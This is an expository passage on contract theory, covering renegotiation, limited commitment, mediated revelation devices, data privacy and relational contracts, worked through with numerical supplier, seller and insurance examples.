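These results assume that the uninformed side makes the offers, which is simpler because its proposals reveal nothing about the agent. Dewatripont and Maskin report that Maskin and Tirole examined the case where the informed side makes them in 1987. With two periods and a single chance to renegotiate, the best renegotiation-proof contract also survives in that case. This is no longer true with three or more periods.

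In *Signalling and Renegotiation in Contractual Relationships*, Poitevin and Beaudry (1993) studied a signalling game, in which the informed side moves first, and allowed unlimited rounds of renegotiation before anyone acts on the contract. They found that the final contracts may still contain distortions. So unlimited renegotiation alone doesn't guarantee efficiency, and Strulovici's result depends on who holds the information and who makes the offers.

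### When renegotiation does little harm

The temptation to renegotiate is weaker when the agent's cost can change over time, as the earlier comparison of promised and preferred outputs showed. The principal's loss from renegotiation falls quickly as the cost becomes less likely to stay the same. With δ = 1 and full separation in the first period, the loss is 1 if the cost never changes, 0.54 if it has a 90% chance of staying the same, 0.2 at 80%, about 0.01 at 70%, and zero at two thirds or below.

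Battaglini (2007), in *Optimality and renegotiation in dynamic contracting*, confirms under general conditions that the full-commitment contract can survive renegotiation even when types are somewhat persistent. When the possibility of renegotiation constrains the principal, it is still optimal for the principal to offer a menu and learn something from the agent's choice. The working-paper version adds that greater persistence never reduces pooling in equilibrium. Constant costs are therefore the hardest case for a principal who can't rule out renegotiation, and many of the starkest results in this literature assume constant costs.

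Renegotiation is also less harmful if it takes place before any goods change hands and the principal has only a limited number of chances to propose it. Suppose the agent makes a single delivery, and the contract offers 8 units for 24 or 4 units for 16. Every agent can first choose 4 units. The principal then learns nothing, so its best new offer is the same menu, and efficient agents now switch to 8 units. The principal earns its full-commitment payoff of 20. In the two-period example, efficient agents could hide their efficiency only by producing the wrong quantity for a whole period.

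In *Contract Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, Evans and Reiche (2014) use this kind of hiding to protect contracts that the principal would not choose once the agent has signed. In one example, a buyer can invest 0.5 to raise its expected valuation of a good. If the seller sets its terms only afterwards, the buyer expects to gain only about 0.42 from investing, so it doesn't invest. A more generous menu, agreed in advance, raises the expected gain to 0.5. The lowest type of buyer that has invested then gets 2.25 units instead of 1, while the highest type gets 9 either way.

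Once the buyer has invested, the seller would like to return to the stingier menu. But the buyer first places an order chosen at random from those meant for its own type and for every lower type. After seeing any such order, the seller thinks low types are more likely than it did before. The generous menu is then the seller's best offer, so the seller offers it again, and the buyer now orders what it really wants.

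Evans and Reiche prove that a plan survives renegotiation exactly when it would be the principal's best choice under some belief more pessimistic than its original one. In the single-delivery example, a menu that assigns the inefficient agent anything from 4 to 6 units meets this condition. A menu that assigns 3 units does not, because the principal would choose a quantity that low only if it believed efficient agents were more common than they are.

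If accepting an offer ends the relationship, the principal may not need commitment. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (Li, 2026) studies a broker who sells customer profiles to a producer with a private production cost. A low-cost producer can profitably serve more customers, so it values a larger dataset more than a high-cost producer does. If the producer refuses an offer, the broker can make a new one, but the first acceptance is final.

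Li shows that a broker who can offer a full menu of datasets and prices earns its full-commitment profit immediately, however patient the parties are. Under Li's assumptions, the best menu includes an option for every type of producer, so the broker has nobody left to bargain with. The supplier menu of 8 or 4 units would work the same way if an agent's acceptance ruled out any later change. But if efficient agents were so common that the principal wanted to exclude the others, it would be tempted to make the excluded agents a second offer.

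The broker can offer only one dataset at one price at a time, so it has to sort producers through a series of offers. Li finds that when the parties are patient, many outcomes are possible, from an immediate sale at a low price to nearly the full-commitment profit. The broker keeps to a profitable sequence of offers because any departure would lead the producer to expect the low price. This threat is credible because extra profiles cost the broker nothing and the producer can ignore those it can't use. Several datasets are therefore equally efficient for the remaining producers, and the broker can keep offering whichever one the threat requires. When higher quality costs more to provide, each type has a single efficient quality. In Li's two-type version of that case, the outcome is essentially unique and becomes efficient as the parties become more patient.

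Li's result for full menus would not apply directly to renewable subscriptions, because the broker could use what it learned from the first sale to set the terms of the next.

Parties who deal repeatedly may not need one contract for the whole relationship. Salanie and Rey showed in 1990 that a series of short-term contracts, each open to renegotiation, can do as well as a long-term one if neither side has relevant private information when they sign. Salanie and Rey (1996), in *On the Value of Commitment with Asymmetric Information*, extended the comparison to agents who do have such information. Renegotiable short-term contracts can then be as efficient as renegotiation-proof long-term contracts, though full commitment may do better.

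Contracts that cover only the current trade can fall short of this because they expose the agent to the ratchet effect, and because the principal will later want to pay different rents from those it would like to promise at the start. Salanie and Rey conclude that some limited commitment seems necessary and sufficient for long-run efficiency.

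## Can a principal do better by learning less?

A principal that never learned the agent's cost could not use it against the agent and would have no reason to renegotiate. So far we have assumed that the principal sees everything the agent does in the first period. The principal could instead arrange to see less, but it would then have to convince the agent that it won't look.

### Why an honest answer is no longer enough

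A principal with full commitment can do as well by asking the agent for its cost as by using any more elaborate procedure. Suppose an auction, several rounds of haggling or some other procedure gives the two types different contracts. The principal can replace it with a form on which the agent reports its cost, and then assign the contract that an agent with that cost would have ended up with. An agent that lies on the form gets only what it could have had by imitating the other type in the original procedure, which it chose not to do. So honesty is a best choice and the outcome stays the same. Economists call this the revelation principle. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* traces the first version to Gibbard in 1973 and says that several researchers, including Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) and Myerson (1979), extended it independently.

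With one-period contracts, the contract's form changes the outcome. Suppose the principal in the supplier example asks for the agent's cost, then buys the pooling quantity of 6 units for 24 whatever the answer. An efficient agent that tells the truth will earn nothing in the second period, while one that claims a cost of 4 and is believed will earn 12, so every efficient agent would lie. This principal can't promise to ignore the answer, as one with full commitment could.

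Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, showed that the principle still partly holds under imperfect commitment. The principal can still ask only for the agent's type, and answering honestly is still one of the agent's best choices. But the agent may not always answer honestly. Pooling, for example, requires every efficient agent to claim a cost of 4, and partial pooling requires some of them to.

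The proof has to show that the form never needs more answers than there are types. Suppose a contract offers three messages, after which the principal believes that the agent is efficient with probability 0, 1/3 or 1. The messages arrive 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, so the beliefs average to the prior of one half. Two simpler contracts use the same beliefs:

- beliefs of 1/3 and 1, arising 75% and 25% of the time;
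- beliefs of 0 and 1, arising equally often.

Both average to one half, and the original contract is the same as using the first with probability 80% and the second with probability 20%. In either one, the agent sends only messages it was already willing to send, and the principal's later offers still fit its beliefs. The agent's payoff is therefore unchanged, and the better of the two earns the principal at least as much as the original.

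This argument requires a finite number of types and a single agent. With two agents, one of the simpler contracts may suit the principal while the other suits the second agent. Evans and Reiche (2007), in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, describe a counterexample by Bester and Strausz in which the principal chooses a number. The principal wants 0 or 2, depending on the first agent's type, the first agent wants 0.5 or 1.5, and the second agent, who has no private information, always wants 1. With three messages, the principal chooses 0, 1 or 2, and no equilibrium with two messages is as good for everyone.

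Evans and Reiche point out that the second agent would gain far more than the principal would lose if the principal learned nothing and always chose 1. If the second agent can pay the principal in advance, two messages are enough again. They prove that such payments restore the result whenever only one agent has private information, and they give an example with two privately informed agents in which the payments do not restore it.

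### A device that shows only a belief

Under Bester and Strausz's result, the agent controls what the principal learns by sometimes lying. Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, give that job to the mechanism. Their principal is again limited to one-period contracts, and each period has the following steps:

1. The principal offers a mechanism, and the agent accepts or refuses it.
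2. An agent that accepts reports its type privately to a device.
3. The device picks a belief about the agent's type, with probabilities that depend on the report.
4. The device picks the current output and payment, using only that belief.
5. Both parties see the belief, the output and the payment. The principal never sees the report.
6. In the next period, the principal offers whatever mechanism is then best for it.

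The output and payment can't depend on the report in any other way, because the principal would then learn more from them than from the stated belief.

Suppose the device in the supplier example leaves half of the efficient agents in the pool. It always shows a belief of 1/3 if the agent reports a cost of 4, and shows 1/3 or 1 with equal probability if the agent reports a cost of 2. With δ = 1, the best terms for these beliefs are as follows.

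| Belief that the agent is efficient | How often | First-period contract | Second-period offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75% | 4.75 units for 19 | 8 units for 26 or 5 units for 20 |
| 1 | 25% | 9.75 units for 39 | 8 units for 16 |

The mechanism has to meet four conditions:

- **Participation.** Each type must expect at least its outside option. An inefficient agent breaks even on either first-period contract, and an efficient one earns 19.5 in total.
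- **Truth-telling.** Neither type may expect to gain by reporting the other's cost. Here each type earns the same whichever belief the device shows, so lying gains nothing.
- **Beliefs that average to the prior.** The device can't make agents look less efficient on average than they are. Here ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = ½.
- **Later offers that fit the beliefs.** Each second-period offer in the table is the principal's best one-period menu at that belief.

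Doval and Skreta prove that a device of this kind can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any sequence of one-period mechanisms, including mechanisms with far richer messages. One main part of the proof shows that an agent's report need not depend on what it told earlier devices. The principal never saw those earlier reports and they don't affect anyone's payoff, so an agent that behaves differently because of them must be indifferent, and averaging its behaviour doesn't change the outcome. The other part shows that even a complicated message informs the principal about the agent only by changing the principal's belief. A message might also randomise the output or select among several possible continuations, but the device and a public lottery can do both.

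Unlike Bester and Strausz's result, this one holds for infinitely many periods and for a continuum of types. The 2020 version of *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* also covers types that change over time. With this result, the principal's problem is to choose a set of beliefs and the terms attached to each, and nobody has to work out how agents of each type would randomise.

### Why the agent need not be indifferent

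Someone who randomises between two contracts must be indifferent between them, or they would always choose the one they prefer. But a device can randomise for an agent who strictly prefers one.

Suppose the first-period contracts are 10 units for 40 and 4.5 units for 18. An efficient agent earns 20 if the device shows a belief of 1 and 19 if it shows 1/3. If agents chose between the contracts themselves and expected second-period offers that fit these beliefs, every efficient agent would take the larger contract, so the belief of 1/3 would be wrong. With the device, an efficient agent that reports honestly has an even chance of 20 or 19, while one that lies gets 19 for certain. Efficient agents therefore report honestly, and the device still leaves them in the pool half the time.

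In the supplier example, this freedom doesn't help the principal, who wants to pay efficient agents as little as possible and so makes them indifferent anyway. The device in the table earns the principal about 37.9, the same as when half of the efficient agents chose to reveal themselves. No device earns more than the 38.5 from full separation at δ = 1 or the 58 from pooling at δ = 2.

*Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz, 2003) gives an example in which the device does help. An employer agrees on a wage and then decides how fast the worker must work. With the wage already fixed, the employer ignores how tiring the work is. The worker is equally likely to be slow or fast. At speed y, a slow worker produces 10y − y² and suffers disutility of y²/5, while a fast worker produces 10y − y²/4 and suffers disutility of y²/6.

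The efficient speed for a fast worker is 12, but an employer that knew it had a fast worker would demand 20, and the wage would have to compensate the worker for the extra speed. Some doubt about whether the worker is fast leads the employer to demand less, because a slow worker's output falls when pushed past a certain speed.

| | Speeds | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each type reveals itself | 5 and 20 | 26.25 |
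| The employer learns nothing | 8 | 27.2 |
| Half of the slow workers claim to be fast | 5 and 10 | 27.5 |
| A device shows about 20% of the slow workers as fast | 5 and 13.3 | 28.7 |
| Full commitment to speeds | 4.1 and 12 | 40.1 |

In the third row, slow workers have to be indifferent between the two speeds, and they break even at both. The device shows a slow worker as slow about 80% of the time, and the worker then gains about 1. Otherwise it shows the worker as fast, and the worker loses about 4. No slow worker would choose that loss, but on average the worker breaks even. The employer can therefore pay a wage for fast work that doesn't cover a slow worker's cost.

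Bester and Strausz also show that the device makes such problems easier to solve. When the device is used and the agent's preferences meet a standard condition, it is enough to stop each type from imitating the next less efficient one, as in the one-period problem, and to check that the outcomes are in the right order. Without the device, any of the incentive constraints might bind, so one has to check every combination.

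Full commitment would still earn the employer much more. The device limits what the employer knows, but the employer can still choose whatever speed suits it.

### Who could run the device?

Bester and Strausz describe the device as a mediator who questions the agent in private and then advises the principal. The mediator could be an independent auditor, a broker, or a computer program that deletes its input.

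The principal would pay the mediator to reveal the agent's report. After the device in the supplier example shows a belief of 1/3, the principal expects to earn 19 in the second period, but it would expect about 22.7 if it knew the agent's cost. It could therefore offer the mediator up to about 3.7 for the report. An agent that expected this would treat a report to the mediator as a report to the principal. The model rules out such a payment by assuming that the principal can commit to the current mechanism, which includes keeping the report sealed afterwards.

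The principal can't get around the seal by later asking the agent what it reported. Doval and Skreta's averaging argument implies that the answer would be useless, because the agent cares about what it once told a device only through what the principal believes now.

The belief also has to be public. If only the principal saw it, the principal would have private information of its own, and its next offer would reveal some of it. Doval and Skreta leave open which outcomes are possible in that case.

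### Posted prices or rationing?

A seller without commitment offers a buyer a single durable good and can try again in the next period if the buyer doesn't take it. Skreta (2006), in *Sequentially Optimal Mechanisms*, proved that posting a price in each period is optimal for the seller over any finite number of periods. Doval and Skreta returned to the problem with two periods and a continuum of valuations starting at zero. They found that, under a standard condition on the distribution of valuations, a sufficiently patient seller can do better by rationing.

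Suppose the buyer's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and the discount factor is 0.95. With full commitment, the seller would charge 50 and never lower the price, which earns 25 on average. Without commitment, its best posted prices are about 47.9 and then 45.7. Most buyers wait for the lower price, and only those with valuations above 91.3 buy immediately. The seller then earns 23.97 on average.

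Suppose the seller asks for 44.4 in the first period, but a buyer that agrees to pay has only a 36% chance of getting the good. The buyer replies to a device, and the seller learns only whether a sale took place. Every buyer with a valuation above 44.4 agrees. If there is no sale, the buyer may have refused or been unlucky, and enough of the unlucky buyers have high valuations that the seller can do no better than a second-period price of 50. The seller earns 24.09, slightly more than it can earn with posted prices.

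This would not work if the seller saw the buyer's reply. The seller would infer from a refusal that the buyer's valuation was below 44.4, and would cut the price to 22.2. A buyer with a valuation of 60 would then gain almost 36 by refusing, compared with an expected gain of about 11.7 from agreeing.

The two results differ because Skreta's seller observes the buyer's message. A buyer who might receive several different outcomes must then be indifferent between them. In the rationing scheme, a buyer prefers getting the good now to missing out, and only the draw decides which happens. Doval and Skreta's full scheme also has a higher price at which the buyers who value the good most get it for certain. They note that the economists Denicolò and Garella proposed rationing for a durable-goods seller in 1999, with the same implicit assumption that the seller sees sales but not requests.

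More powerful mechanisms don't always help a seller without commitment, because its future self can use them too. Doval and Skreta say this makes it unclear whether such mechanisms help over more than two periods. In *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, Doval and Skreta (2019) find that when the buyer has two possible valuations and there is no final date, a seller free to choose any mechanism does no better or worse than one that posts prices, so the Coase conjecture still applies. Beccuti (2014) reaches a similar result for a seller that offers the same buyer a new unit each period, except that posted prices are no longer optimal if the buyer is sufficiently less patient than the seller.

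### Not looking

Few contracts use a randomising device, but many organisations don't observe certain things. For example, if Dewatripont and Maskin's insurer can't see first-period employment, it has learned nothing by the time it might renegotiate.

The supplier example shows the same effect. Suppose a long-term contract can be renegotiated, δ = 1, and the agent ships directly to the principal's customers, so the principal sees nothing until a single invoice arrives at the end. The contract pays 48 for 8 units in each period or 32 for 4 units in each. Halfway through, the principal would like to raise an inefficient agent's output to 6 units, but it can't tell which agents are inefficient. If it made the offer to everyone, it would gain 2 of surplus half the time and pay 4 more in rent the other half. So it leaves the contract unchanged and earns 40, the same as with full commitment, instead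 of 39.

The principal would still want to check the shipping records. If it could do so secretly, it would find the inefficient agents and gain 2 from each, or an average of 1 across all agents. A promise not to read records it can easily get is therefore not credible. Agents will believe the principal is uninformed only if checking is impossible or costs more than 1.

Jacques Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) applies the idea to dismissal. Suppose half of all workers are able. When they make an effort, able workers succeed 80% of the time and the others 40%. An employer that sees only a failure should conclude that the worker has a 25% chance of being able. A replacement has a 50% chance of being able, so the employer will carry out a threat to dismiss anyone who fails. But an employer that watches closely may already know that the worker is able and will then keep them after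 a failure. An able worker who knows this has less reason to make an effort.

Here too the employer has to be unable to find out whether a worker was merely unlucky, since it would rather keep an able worker who was. Distance can prevent it from finding out. A company that buys parts from an independent supplier usually sees only the parts and the delivery dates, while it can question the head of an in-house division about every delay. Keeping the supplier outside the company makes it harder for the company to accept excuses, even true ones.

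### Sellers that keep no records

A shop that records purchases can use the records to set later prices or sell them to someone who will. Suppose the buyer from the rental example, who values a good at 5 with probability 80% and at 3 otherwise, deals with one seller now and another later. The discount factor is again 0.9.

If the first seller keeps its records private, both sellers charge 5 and each earns 4. If it sells them, the second seller will charge 5 to buyers who bought from the first seller and 3 to those who refused. A high-value buyer who foresees this will pay the first seller no more than 3.2, so the first seller earns 2.56 from sales. The records are worth at most 0.54 to the second seller, which brings the first seller's total to at most 3.1. This is less than 4, so the first seller does better by keeping its records private, even though nobody requires it to.

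But if buyers suspect nothing, the first seller can charge 5 and sell the records as well, for a total of 4.54. Curtis Taylor's *Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information* (2004) found that firms gain from trading customer data when customers don't anticipate it, but prefer confidentiality when customers do.

Giacomo Calzolari and Alessandro Pavan, in *On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting* (2006), found that the first seller does best to disclose nothing when three conditions hold: the first seller has no direct interest in the later trade, a buyer who values one good highly tends to value the other highly, and the buyer's preferences over the second trade don't depend on what happened in the first. If any of these fails, disclosure can be better for the first seller, even if the second seller pays nothing for the information.

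A seller also has little to gain from keeping records of a repeat buyer's purchases. Banchio and Yang (2021) study a monopolist that sells one item per period to a consumer whose valuation changes over time but tends to persist. The seller bases each price on past purchases and can't commit to future prices. Under a standard restriction on what the seller may infer from unexpected behaviour, it never earns more than it would by posting all its prices in advance.

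It is hard for a seller to commit to privacy because it can still profit from breaking its promise after customers have paid. In the example, a seller that has charged trusting customers 5 could make another 0.54 by selling their records. A seller that takes cash and asks for no names has no customer records to sell, so its customers don't need to trust it.

### Social insurance that doesn't ask

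Governments face a version of this problem when they insure people against unemployment. *Social Insurance, Information Revelation, and Lack of Commitment* (Golosov and Iovino, 2021) considers a population in which each person privately learns whether they have a job opportunity. The government wants to maximise everybody's welfare. It promises in advance that those who report an opportunity will be at least as well off as those who don't, since otherwise nobody would report one.

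Once it has the reports, even a benevolent government would prefer to break this promise. It would make those who can work support the rest, leaving the workers worse off than people without jobs. Golosov and Iovino assume at first that the government suffers a fixed loss if it breaks the promise. It gains more from breaking the promise when more people have reported that they can work, so if the loss is small, the government can keep the promise only if some people report nothing.

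Golosov and Iovino show that it is better to divide the population at random into two groups than to have everyone report some of the time, even though everyone is identical at the start. Everyone in one group reveals whether they can work, and nobody in the other group reveals anything.

To get any reports from a group, the government has to cut benefits for all its jobless members, so that working is at least as attractive as claiming to have no opportunity. If only a few of those who could work come forward, the whole group gets lower benefits for little extra output. The government's temptation to break its promises rises only in proportion to the number of reports. So if it can collect only a limited number before it would break its promises, it should collect them all from the same group and none from everyone else. Those who don't report are better off, because their benefits don't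 have to be low enough to make anyone work. This non-reporting group shrinks as the government's loss from breaking promises rises, and disappears once that loss reaches the difference in welfare between a government that can see job opportunities and one that has to rely on reports.

Golosov and Iovino compare the two groups to unemployment and disability insurance. Unemployment benefits are lower than disability benefits and push people to look for work. Disability benefits require little of recipients, and fewer than 1% of those who start receiving them in the United States ever return to the labour force. The government can assign people to the groups using any characteristic unrelated to whether they have a job opportunity, so it doesn't need a lottery. Golosov and Iovino suggest using the severity of back pain.

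In the United States, 59% of applicants for disability benefits have musculoskeletal conditions or mental disorders, which doctors often find hard to verify. Golosov and Iovino cite an estimate that the Great Recession directly caused 8.9% of the awards made between 2008 and 2012. In Norway, mass layoffs in bankruptcies more than doubled workers' probability of claiming permanent disability. Many economists see such findings as evidence of poor design, because people who could work are getting benefits meant for those who can't, but in Golosov and Iovino's model the same pattern is efficient. The findings don't show which view is right, since lax screening would produce them whether or not governments have trouble keeping promises.

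When the model runs over many periods, people reveal less if the government has promised them a better future. They would work fewer hours if they took a job, so the government gains less from knowing that they can work. If jobs are permanent, unemployment benefits fall over time, and anyone who moves to the more generous benefit keeps it for good.

The government's ignorance about this second group is credible because only the recipients know whether they could work. If it later wanted to put the able ones to work, it would have to ask them whether they could, and they would have an incentive to say they couldn't.

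## Can repeated dealings keep the principal honest?

A principal that knows an agent's cost may still pay what it promised if it would lose future business by breaking the promise. Economists call an agreement kept for this reason a relational contract. They mostly study such contracts for things no court can judge, such as the quality of a part or the care a worker takes, because the parties then have little else to rely on.

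Suppose the supplier relationship has no final date, δ is the discount factor between periods (now less than 1), and no court can verify what the agent delivers. The principal knows that the agent's cost is 2 and has promised 24 for 8 units, payable after delivery. If it refuses to pay, it saves 24 but the agent leaves. If it pays, it keeps units worth 48 and earns 24 in every later period too. The promise is credible only if

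24 ≤ 24 × δ/(1 − δ)

which requires δ to be at least one half. This is the general test for a self-enforcing promise: the gain from breaking it today must not exceed the discounted value of the cooperation that would be lost.

The agent can cheat too. If a court enforces part of the payment as a fixed wage, the agent can collect the wage, deliver nothing and leave. A larger bonus discourages this but makes the principal more tempted not to pay. The fixed wage determines how the two share the later gains. By choosing the wage and the bonus together, they can keep both promises credible whenever the cost of today's output is no more than the total surplus they would lose. Here the condition is 16 ≤ 32 × δ/(1 − δ), so a δ of one third is enough.

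### Why one agent is a weak enforcer

This test assumes that the agent really would leave. If a court can enforce one-period contracts, the principal can break its promise without withholding a payment, by offering 17 for the next 8 units. The agent knows that a court will enforce that payment, which is 1 more than its cost. It can't go back to hiding its cost. It can still refuse the offer and leave, but then it would earn nothing instead of a profit of 1.

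Refusing makes sense only if the agent expects it to bring back the old terms. With no final date, such expectations can be self-fulfilling. Chakrabarti and Kim (2022), in *Optimal Equilibrium Contracts in the Infinite Horizon with No Commitment Across Periods*, show that a principal with a single agent can then offer the second-best contract, the best possible when the agent's type is private, in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The equilibrium relies on a carrot-and-stick strategy instead of an advance payment. But Gerardi and Maestri found that when refusing an offer ends the relationship for good, a patient firm either pools its workers or dismisses the unproductive ones at the start. Even an agent that can refuse and stay may not get the old terms back. If both sides expect the principal to pay 16 from now on, that expectation can be self-fulfilling too, and the theory doesn't determine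 which expectation they will hold.

### Costs that change and costs that don't

*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin 2003) studies an agent that draws a new cost every period and so always has something left to reveal. Suppose the agent's unit cost is 2 or 4 with equal probability each period, and no court can verify its output. To get 6 units instead of none when the cost is 4, the principal must promise a bonus of 24. When the cost is 2, the agent could earn 12 by making those 6 units, so the bonus for 8 units, which cost 16 to make, must be at least 28. Future surplus averages 25 per period, so the parties can sustain efficient output only if 28 ≤ 25 × δ/(1 − δ), which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.53. At δ = 0.5, the best they can do is about 7.2 units at the low cost and 5.2 at the high cost, with a top bonus of 24.6.

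The limit on bonuses can also lead to pooling. Each higher output needs a higher bonus, so the principal is most tempted to break its promise when the agent is most productive. Levin finds that it may be best for the agent to supply the same inefficient effort whatever its cost. But the parties could still separate the types, because an agent that reveals a low cost today gets no worse terms tomorrow.

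If the agent's type never changes, they may not have that choice. *Relational Incentive Contracts with Persistent Private Information* (Malcomson, 2015) considers an agent whose type can fall anywhere in a continuous range and whose effort no court can verify. If the parties can't sustain the efficient level of effort once the agent has revealed its type, both can gain from more effort, so they raise it as far as they can. They reach the limit when the agent is indifferent between working and leaving with the fixed wage after doing no work.

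A slightly less productive agent that has posed as this one can also collect the wage, do nothing and leave. Its future payoff is then the same as that of the agent it imitated, so it loses nothing later by overstating its productivity. A more productive agent that understates its productivity still earns a rent in every later period. As in Laffont and Tirole's regulation model, the parties therefore can't deter both lies across a continuous range of types, and some types must pool.

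In Laffont and Tirole's model, this happens because the principal takes all the later gains. Malcomson's result holds however the two sides divide them. It requires instead that the parties never settle for future terms that both would like to improve. If they could commit to too little effort later, separating the types now would be easier. With only two types, full separation can be possible. Malcomson also finds that, under certain conditions, pooling remains unavoidable when the agent's type has a small chance of changing each period.

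The result applies only to agents whose efficient effort cannot be sustained, and there may be few of them. In Malcomson's example, where the cost of effort rises with its square, when δ = 0.9 these agents' output ranges from the lowest that can sustain a relationship to 12.5% above that. When δ = 0.6, the highest output in the range is three times the lowest. Malcomson adds that δ also reflects the chance that the relationship will continue and that the principal will notice shirking, so it may be well below the parties' pure discount factor.

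*Grouping Agents with Persistent Types* (Malcomson, 2021) examines how much the parties can still learn. Among agents for whom efficient effort is unattainable, the finest sorting that meets the paper's conditions for avoiding renegotiation creates a finite and usually small number of groups. If δ is above about 0.62, sorting ends within two periods. If the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, sorting can occur only if δ is two thirds or lower, and it creates at most two groups. At δ = 0.9, sorting requires a cost that is closer to proportional to effort, and there are rarely more than about six groups. As with one-period contracts, a longer future makes it harder to tell agents apart.

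Malcomson connects this to the grades firms assign to employees and the few categories into which Toyota sorts its suppliers. The match is suggestive, but grades are also easier to administer than individual terms, so their existence doesn't show that firms can't learn more.

### Many agents who see how the principal treats each other

A principal with many agents has more to lose by cheating one of them, because the others still have information that it wants and could withhold. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025) models this threat. The principal deals forever with a continuum of agents, so many that no single one matters. Each agent's cost is either low or high and never changes. A court enforces contracts for the current period only.

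In each period, an agent who has kept quiet so far can announce that its cost is low. The principal offers one contract to agents who stay quiet. It offers those who announce a different contract for the current period and promises them a series of contracts for later periods. An agent can leave at any time but can't come back. If the principal breaks a promise to anyone, everybody sees it, and no other agent reveals a low cost again.

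The other agents lose nothing by carrying out this punishment. After a breach, the principal treats all unidentified agents as inefficient, so an efficient agent that hasn't revealed its type earns at least as much as before. It also has good reason to keep its type private, since the principal would now exploit any agent that revealed itself as efficient. When the principal has only one agent, by contrast, that agent can punish it only by giving up profitable work.

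Suppose that in the supplier example, inefficient agents have a unit cost of 6 instead of 4, and only 20% of agents are efficient, still with a unit cost of 2. The efficient output for an inefficient agent is then 4 units, which yields a surplus of 8. If the principal learned nothing about agents' costs, it would pay every agent 24 for 4 units each period and earn 8 from each, while efficient agents would earn 16.

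Let Πt be the principal's average profit per period and per agent from period t onwards if it keeps all its promises, and let Rt be the share of agents that have already revealed a low cost. The principal keeps its promises only if, in every period,

Πt ≥ Rt × SE + (1 − Rt) × SI

where SE and SI are the largest possible surpluses with an efficient and an inefficient agent, here 32 and 8. Ekmekci and colleagues call this the non-reneging constraint. The right-hand side is what the principal could earn after a breach, by paying the agents it has identified only their cost and treating all the others as inefficient. If 10% of agents have revealed themselves, that comes to 3.2 + 7.2 = 10.4 per period, and keeping its promises must be worth at least as much.

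### Early rewards and later exploitation

An efficient agent can earn about 16 per period by hiding its efficiency, so the principal has to give it a reward of equal value for revealing it. The principal wants to pay as early as possible, because a payment in the current period is enforceable and the principal is no longer tempted to withhold what it has already paid.

The principal can't pay the whole reward at once, because an inefficient agent might take the money and leave. So the principal must pay no more for any quantity than an inefficient agent's cost of making it. For 8 units the limit is 48, which gives an efficient agent a profit of 32. With δ = 0.99, the efficient agent needs 69 periods at this rate to match a profit of 16 per period forever. After that, the principal pays the agent 16 for 8 units, which leaves the agent no profit. Ekmekci and colleagues call these two stages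 the reward phase and the exploitation phase.

The principal can shorten the reward phase by asking for more output than is efficient. If the agent is paid 60 to make 10 units, it earns 40 per period and the reward phase needs to last only 51 periods. The last two units cost 4 to make and are worth only 2, but the principal owes the agent less, and for fewer periods. In the best plan, an agent's output and pay are highest when it first reveals its private information and then fall until the reward phase ends.

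Efficient agents must also reveal themselves gradually. If there were a last group to come forward, the principal would have nothing more to learn afterward and would stop paying rewards. An agent in that group would foresee this and stay hidden. The plan also can't include a pause in which nobody comes forward. The principal would be paying rewards and learning nothing during the pause, so it would be more tempted to break its promises before the pause than after it. It could therefore have some of the later agents reveal themselves sooner without making it worthwhile to break its promises, and would earn more.

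In the best plan that reveals any information, some efficient agents reveal that they are efficient in every period, and all of them eventually do. The contract for agents who have not done so initially sets a quantity below 4 units, to make hiding less profitable. The quantity approaches 4 as efficient agents leave this group.

A capable worker in this model gets a major promotion, followed by a long decline in pay and workload. Ekmekci and colleagues see the same pattern among IT contractors, whose rates fall once a project moves from setup to maintenance, and television actors, such as the main cast of *The Simpsons*, who accepted a large pay cut in 2011. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because contractors' rates may fall when the work gets easier, and the cast took the cut to keep the show on the air.

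### When the threat is strong enough

Whether the principal keeps its promises depends on what it gains by waiting one more period before breaking them. Suppose the same small number of agents come forward each period, and the principal then owes each of them 48 for 8 units in every period for 69 periods.

The principal learns about one more group by waiting. From the next period on, it could earn 32 instead of 8 from each agent in this group, an extra 24 per period. With δ = 0.99, this is worth 24 × 99 = 2,376 per agent today.

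But the principal must meanwhile pay the 69 earlier groups it still owes rewards. It earns nothing from these agents, because each agent's 8 units are worth exactly the 48 the principal pays for them. After a breach, it would earn 32 from each. Waiting therefore costs 69 × 32 = 2,208 for each agent in the new group. That is less than 2,376, so the principal keeps its promises for another period and then faces the same choice.

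With a fixed population, the groups can't stay the same size forever, but if the parties are patient, each group can be only slightly smaller than the last. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that the comparison then gives a necessary and sufficient condition, apart from the borderline case in which the two sides are equal. When unit costs are constant and δ is close enough to 1, the best plan reveals information if, for some output q that the principal could demand during the reward phase,

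SE − SI > ln[q/(q − qI)] × [SE − SI(q)]

Here qI is the inefficient agent's efficient output, SI(q) is the surplus when an inefficient agent makes q units, and q lies between the efficient agent's efficient output and the most an agent can make. The logarithm is the length of the reward phase multiplied by 1 − δ. If the left-hand side is smaller than the right-hand side for every such q, the principal learns nothing. When costs are not proportional to output, the difference between the two types' costs of making q units replaces q in the logarithm, and the difference between their costs of making qI units replaces qI.

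The table applies the test to different pairs of costs, assuming no agent can make more than 10 units. The third column uses whichever output makes the rewards cheapest.

| Unit costs | Gain from knowing an agent is efficient | Lowest cost of rewards | Does the principal learn? | Efficient agents must be fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 14 | 20.1 | No | 56% |
| 2 and 5 | 19.5 | 22.1 | No | 39% |
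| 2 and 6 | 24 | 21.4 | Yes | 25% |
| 3 and 6 | 16.5 | 16.9 | No | 33% |

With the original costs of 2 and 4, a patient principal learns nothing in this model, however many agents are watching. This is why the example needed a larger cost difference.

Making the two types more alike doesn't help the principal. An efficient agent then gains less by hiding its low cost, but the principal must also pay it less in each period to avoid attracting inefficient agents. At a given output, the reward phase therefore stays the same length, while the information becomes less valuable. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that, for a given high cost and a large enough maximum output, the principal can learn the agent's type only if the low cost is below a threshold. When the high cost is 6, the threshold is about 2.8.

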